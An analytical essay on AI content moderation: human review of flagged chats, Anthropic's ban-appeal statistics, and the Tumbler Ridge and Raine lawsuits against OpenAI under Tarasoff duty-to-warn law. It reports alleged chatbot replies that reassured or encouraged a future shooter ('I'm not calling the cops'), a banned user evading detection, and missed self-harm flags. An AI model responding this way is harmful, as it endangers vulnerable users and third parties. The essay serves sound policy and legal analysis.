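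On Azure, for example, Microsoft's human reviewers can see prompts and completions only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a suspicious pattern. Reviewers use locked-down computers called Secure Access Workstations, look up individual requests by number, and need temporary approval from a team manager. For services deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are Microsoft employees located there. Microsoft also stores the material for human review in the customer's own region. These arrangements presumably help European customers meet their data protection duties, but reviewers can still read material that a customer would prefer to keep private.

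Microsoft warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate if a business opts out of human review. Automated review can continue, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the business to accept human review.

In 2026, the argument over who may read users' chats intensified. Some business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's replies. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored chats by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic normally deletes the data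 after 30 days but may keep flagged material longer.

This did not satisfy many regulated companies, including banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the customers objected only to who did the reviewing. Rules on legal privilege or non-public financial information often restrict who may see a document, and the customers' own staff already had clearance.

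After consulting more than 100 businesses, Anthropic announced a scheme that lets them store the data and receive the flags themselves, so its own employees no longer have to review anything. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. The customer has to supply the reviewer. For the hypothetical bank, this would mean a second review queue, because Anthropic's system looks for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords and would not catch bad investment advice.

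OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, which looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. Employees do not see the content even after a flag, unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check the main claim until OpenAI published the technical details.

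These arrangements are for businesses. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can't choose who reviews their flagged chats and has less bargaining power than a large company. Governments can also request stored chats. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is a small number for a service with more than a billion users, but the possibility of such requests is a good reason for a deployer to delete reviewed chats once it no longer needs them.

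The bank has an advantage in human review because its staff already handle confidential information. It should still tell customers plainly that a person may read flagged messages, and it should hide names and account numbers from reviewers who don't need them.

### Anthropic's appeals

Appeals seem like a simple way to measure how often a company's decisions are wrong. Anthropic publishes appeal numbers for banned accounts every six months. Its *Platform Security* (2025) covers late 2024, and the August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting* cover later periods.

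| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The last rate is 42,000/398,000, or 10.6%. These rates do not show that Anthropic made the right decision 97% of the time in 2025 and 89% in early 2026.

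In early 2026 there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and the users who appealed were probably not typical. A spammer with a thousand accounts may not bother to defend any of them, while an innocent user who depends on Claude for work has a strong reason to appeal. The 42,000 overturned bans were 0.4% of the total, which would be the share of wrongful bans if everyone who didn't appeal deserved theirs. If those users were innocent as often as the ones who appealed, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The number could be even higher, because the people who decide appeals can also make mistakes.

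The bans also cover much more than unsafe content. Anthropic can ban an account for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, so a banned user may never have asked for anything harmful. The 2025 editions mentioned only the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may use Claude for. The broader description appeared in January 2026, but that edition still reported a 3% success rate, so the new wording doesn't explain the later jump to 11%.

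Bans apply to accounts rather than single outputs. One ban may follow dozens of flagged conversations, and a blocked reply usually doesn't lead to a ban. Anthropic could ban only people who deserve it even if its filter blocks far too many harmless answers.

Bans and appeals both rose roughly eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026, but overturned bans rose 25-fold. These totals fit several explanations. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly as the numbers grew, or one faulty rule may have caught a large group of innocent users. The company may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, in which case the higher overturn rate would be good news.

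### Human and automated decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to report on their use of automation in moderation. According to OpenAI's report for 2024, trained people typically make the individual findings that can lead to an account ban, and internal experts regularly check their work. Software then counts each account's violations, sends warnings and can automatically cut off access after repeated misuse. A person handles any appeal.

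Custom versions of ChatGPT, which users build and share, get less human review. Software can remove one from OpenAI's store before a person looks at it. The builder can then change it or appeal. Automatic removal is reasonable here because a wrongly removed chatbot can return to the store the next day with little harm done.

The reports are easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that when one piece of content leads to several actions, OpenAI counts each separately. OpenAI also counts some warnings as suspensions because the EU's form has fixed categories, so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of users who lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and notes that the form does not always suit such a service.

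To estimate how often it wrongly bans people, a company could take a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and give them to reviewers who don't know the original decision. If 50 bans in a sample of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, the company could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 3.6% and 6.4%. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 would take one person about a month.

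## Whether a company must act on danger that its filters find

Banning a dangerous user does not protect the people he might hurt. Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that he will bring a gun to his local branch on Friday. The filter flags the message, a reviewer reads it, and the bank closes his account. On Friday he shoots a cashier. Without the filter, the bank could have said that it knew nothing about the threat, but now the cashier's family can show which employee read it and when.

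It is unclear whether the law requires the bank to call anyone. Several lawsuits against OpenAI depend on this question. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the company reviewed a user's violent chats and banned her but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company's software allegedly flagged hundreds of messages from a suicidal boy, but nothing stopped the conversation.

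### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Complaints that became public on December 8, 2026 quote chats between ChatGPT and Jesse Van Rootselaar, the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in spring 2025 she allegedly told the chatbot that she thought about a mass attack. ChatGPT allegedly answered that dark thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realised. She replied that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them.

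In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account without telling anyone outside the company, because OpenAI reported this itself.

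The dispute is about how OpenAI reached its decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that employees debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. British Columbia alleges that the reviewers recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management refused. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) explains that the province names Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who refused, and relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

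Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that other claimants accuse the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, of blocking the referral. OpenAI denies it. If the claim is true, concern for the company's reputation made the public less safe, the opposite of what the optimistic argument about bad publicity predicts. A vague threshold also leaves room for mixed motives, so the people involved may disagree about what decided the matter. Messages from June 2025 would be much better evidence than anyone's memory.

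After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch it, and the company found the account only after her name became public. About six months before the shooting, which was after the ban, she allegedly asked ChatGPT whether people would idolise her as a female shooter.

In another alleged exchange, she asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall. The chatbot replied that it took her seriously and added, "I'm not calling the cops." Johnson's article does not date this exchange. If it came before the ban, the reviewers may have seen a named target, which would be hard to reconcile with O'Leary's explanation. If it came afterwards, the main failure was letting a banned user return unnoticed.

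On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. Dozens of people were injured.

### The letter and the lawsuits

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, the means or the timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

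The letter also says that work on the criteria began "several months ago", so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to cases it has recently closed, but the letter does not mention OpenAI doing this. If OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it banned over violence in 2025, it might have reported Van Rootselaar before the shooting.

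In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not told the police about the banned account, but he did not say that the law had required it to.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families sued OpenAI in California, accusing it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Thirty new plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

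The province filed its own suit on September 21. It says in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province wants money for its emergency response, a replacement school and mental health support, and a court order making OpenAI change how it detects and handles threats of violence.

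OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims on two main grounds. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the local police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and many of the witnesses and records are there. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answered that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States. OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police. A less redacted text of the motion making that second argument became public on December 7, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

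In the motion, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers are good evidence that the model's safety training often worked. They also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have seen the danger, since few users can have triggered 1,800 refusals. A refusal by software doesn't mean that any employee knew about it, but a company can easily count refusals and send the accounts with the most to a reviewer.

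OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says that after several cautious replies she complained about the new model, said she would use a different AI, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If so, the stricter replies led her to mostly stop using ChatGPT but did not make her less dangerous.

In the main ruling so far, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all the chats. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley allowed redactions of advice on making weapons and of references to living people. She described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor" as a central issue in the cases, according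 to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She has not found that those responses were negligent or that OpenAI should have called the police.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their complaint is unusual because so much of it consists of figures that they attribute to the company's own systems:

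- The moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%.
- The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025.
- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

According to the complaint, the system never ended a conversation or alerted anyone, and it gave a score of zero to an alarming photograph that Adam sent in his last hours.

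Such a steep rise in flags from one user over four months is a warning even if the individual scores are poorly calibrated. A filter that scores messages one at a time cannot detect it, so detection requires software that counts flags per user and triggers a response when the count climbs.

In the answer it filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. It said ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had misused the product, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred everyone from getting around its safeguards. That history is relevant to causation. The argument about terms is weaker, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public can foresee that teenagers will break such rules. As with the 1,800 refusals,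 the referrals to help suggest that the software repeatedly detected the danger.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on suicide before Adam died. No court seems to have decided the case yet.

The Raines do not need to show that OpenAI should have called the police. Adam was a user, and the company could have protected him inside its product, for example by ending the conversation or having a person review it. This makes it easier to argue that OpenAI owed him reasonable care, though his parents still have to prove that its failure to take that care caused his suicide. At Tumbler Ridge, the people in danger were strangers to OpenAI, and the company could protect them only by reporting a user to someone else.

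### From Tarasoff to chatbots

The argument for a duty to warn usually starts with a California case about psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

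In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that if a therapist concludes, or should conclude by the standards of the profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this can mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or doing something else.

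Applied to chatbots, the argument has four premises, and together they are supposed to show that the company must act:

| Premise | In *Tarasoff* | At OpenAI in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| It knew about the danger | The patient told his psychologist | Reviewers examined the chats, and OpenAI banned the user |
| It could foresee the harm | The victim was easy to identify | OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan |
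| It could have prevented the harm | Someone could have warned the victim | The police could have visited the user |
| Acting would have cost little | It meant breaking one patient's confidence | It meant a rule for hundreds of millions of users |

OpenAI cannot easily deny knowledge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its employees read at least some of the chats. It can deny knowledge more easily in other cases. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Raine*, the knowledge may have existed only as scores in a database. The *Tarasoff* standard partly covers that situation because it includes what a therapist should have concluded, but chatbot reviewers are not an established profession with standards that a court could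 apply.

Foreseeability is harder for the claimants to prove. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that if released he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable person and a general warning to the neighbourhood would have done little good. A later California law limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

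The reported chats mention a mall in Edmonton and a high-rise in Calgary but not the school in Tumbler Ridge, so a warning to the mall would not have saved anyone. But OpenAI could have reported Van Rootselaar to the police without knowing her target. In *Thompson*, the court worried about alarming a whole neighbourhood to no purpose. That reasoning fits this case badly, because OpenAI would have had to tell only one police force about one person.

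The third premise is less certain than the province implied in its sentence about one telephone call. In *Tarasoff*, somebody did call the police, and it did not help. The RCMP might have visited Van Rootselaar in June 2025, taken away any guns and got her into treatment, or they might have found a calm teenager who said she had been writing fiction. The claimants have to show that a report would probably have prevented the shooting, which is difficult to prove either way because the shooting happened eight months later.

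Even if all four premises are true, a duty does not follow under ordinary American law. A stranger who sees someone drowning and could save him at no risk usually has no legal duty to try. Courts make an exception if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or with the dangerous person, and *Tarasoff* depended on the relationship between therapist and patient. The court also held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar, even though they knew of the threat and had questioned him.

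OpenAI relies on this point in its motion, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A therapist examines patients, treats them for months and is professionally trained to judge how dangerous they are, whereas OpenAI has over a billion users and has never met most of them.

The claimants' first answer is that the relationship is closer than OpenAI admits, since users confide in ChatGPT, the company can cut them off, and it now pays mental health experts to assess difficult cases. Courts do sometimes recognise new special relationships. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities have one with their students during classes, in a case where a university knew about a student's delusions before he stabbed a classmate. But that ruling protected people inside the relationship, so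 it helps a user like Adam Raine more than it helps a pupil in Tumbler Ridge who had no dealings with OpenAI.

The plaintiffs can also answer that OpenAI was never a bystander. A person who helps to create a danger generally has to take reasonable care, whatever the relationship. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her prepare, as the plaintiffs allege, they can argue that the company made the danger worse. Bot Mutiny relays TechCrunch's observation that OpenAI, in its defence, does not necessarily deny what the chatbot wrote. This argument is probably the plaintiffs' better one, because it does not depend on comparing a chatbot to a therapist. But it depends on the full chats, including the 1,800 refusals, and OpenAI can reply that a few bad answers added little to a danger that already existed.

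*Tarasoff* is also the wrong precedent for suicide cases. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that their daughter might kill herself. The court left open a claim that the psychiatrist had treated her carelessly, which resembles the Raines' claim that ChatGPT was badly designed.

### Privacy, false alarms and the incentive not to look

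Privacy is as much a concern for police referrals as for human review. When the New York Times and other publishers sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, OpenAI (2025) told the court that all parties agreed the material included a "massive amount" of private and even legally privileged information. A referral is a much smaller intrusion, because it concerns one account that a person has already reviewed. But if users expect that a chatbot might report them, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts. Similarly, a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that therapy patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment, which would put the public in more danger.

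Privacy law often allows a company to warn of danger but does not require it to. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages to American authorities if it believes in good faith that someone's life is in immediate danger, and Canada's federal privacy law also has an exception for emergencies. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT at all.

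False alarms are a more serious objection. Nobody knows how many people who discuss violence with a chatbot go on to commit it. **Assume**, purely for illustration, that one user in ten million would carry out a serious attack in a given year. Among a billion users, that is 100 people. Suppose the filters and reviewers find 80 of them, and wrongly report only one in 100,000 of everyone else. The share of reports that concern a real attacker would be

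$$\frac{80}{80 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.8\%$$

so the police would hear about 125 harmless people for every dangerous one.

Reporting may still be worthwhile at that ratio. If police visits stopped half of the 80 attackers, they would prevent one attack for every 250 or so visits, and many people would accept that. Suppose the company then lowers its threshold, so that it finds 90 of the 100 attackers but wrongly reports one user in 10,000. The ten extra attackers come with 90,000 extra false reports, and each additional attack prevented takes about 18,000 visits. A duty to report strong cases therefore makes much more sense than a duty to report anything alarming.

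The harm from a false report also varies. Some of the 10,000 would be novelists or angry teenagers. Others would be people in real trouble who never meant to hurt anyone. A visit might get them help, but armed police sometimes hurt or kill people in a mental health crisis. In some countries, a report about a user's political anger could put him in prison, so a company with users around the world can't safely apply one rule everywhere.

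The last objection is that a duty based on knowledge gives companies a reason not to look for danger. OpenAI faces these lawsuits partly because it ran a filter and had people check the results. A competitor that never looked could say that it knew nothing. Some business customers already use arrangements, for good privacy reasons, under which the provider's employees do not see chats even after a filter flags them. A legal duty could give companies a worse reason to adopt these arrangements for everyone, which is to avoid liability.

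American law on child sexual abuse material offers a partial solution. It requires providers to report apparent material that they know about, but not to search for it. Many, including OpenAI, search anyway, which suggests that a duty to report does not always discourage companies from looking. The comparison is imperfect because an illegal image is itself the crime and is usually easy to recognise, while a violent message may be a plan, a fantasy or a short story.

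Courts could instead hold companies responsible for what they should have known. That would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but it could require companies to read far more private chats. A narrower statute seems better. It could require companies to report a threat when a reviewer concludes that it is credible and serious, and protect them if they honestly misjudge, whether by reporting a harmless user or by failing to report a dangerous one. California's law on therapists is somewhat similar, since a therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

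### Whom OpenAI now tells

OpenAI still tells no one but the user about most bans. It tells the police when it concludes that a conversation shows an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The threshold in June 2025 also required the risk to be imminent and credible, so the main change is that a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon or a date for OpenAI to find such a risk. OpenAI must also be interpreting "imminent" more loosely, because it says that it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police, even though the attack came eight months after the ban.

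OpenAI has treated danger to the user differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That autumn it began letting parents link their account to their teenager's. If software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message and push notification. Parents cannot read the chats, and the notice contains only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could receive similar notices.

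These notices depend on cooperation, but a teenager can use an account that no parent has linked, and a lonely adult may have nobody to name. A relative is also the wrong person to notify if they may be the target. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother. A vague notice about "distress" might have led her family to get help, or it might have prompted them to confront her without knowing how dangerous that was.

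The customer who plans to bring a gun to his branch on Friday is the easy case. He has given the target, the means and the time, so the bank should call the police and the branch at once, whether or not the law requires it. A customer who writes that he sometimes dreams about hurting the staff is a much harder case. Before such a message arrives, the bank should settle who will decide whether to report it and how quickly. It should also get advice from someone trained to assess threats, and record its reasons if it decides not to report. The press office should have no say, partly because its involvement would make the decision easier to attack in court and partly because it has no expertise in violence.

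### Canada's response

Canada had no general AI law to apply. A broad AI bill lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. After the shooting, federal ministers met OpenAI on February 24, 2026, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that new regulation could come if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*.

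Apart from the looser criteria, OpenAI promised to

- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- point users in distress to help in their own area
- get better at detecting banned users who return
- periodically reassess the thresholds of its filters for violence.

The third promise deals with a failure that OpenAI has admitted. OpenAI could keep the fourth without achieving much, because the letter does not specify how many dangerous users the filters should catch or who outside the company would check. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never made the promised reforms. The court order that the province is requesting would make some of these promises binding, but only on OpenAI, and only if the province wins.

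The direct contacts with police may save hours once OpenAI decides to make a report, but they would not have helped in June 2025, when the company decided against making one.
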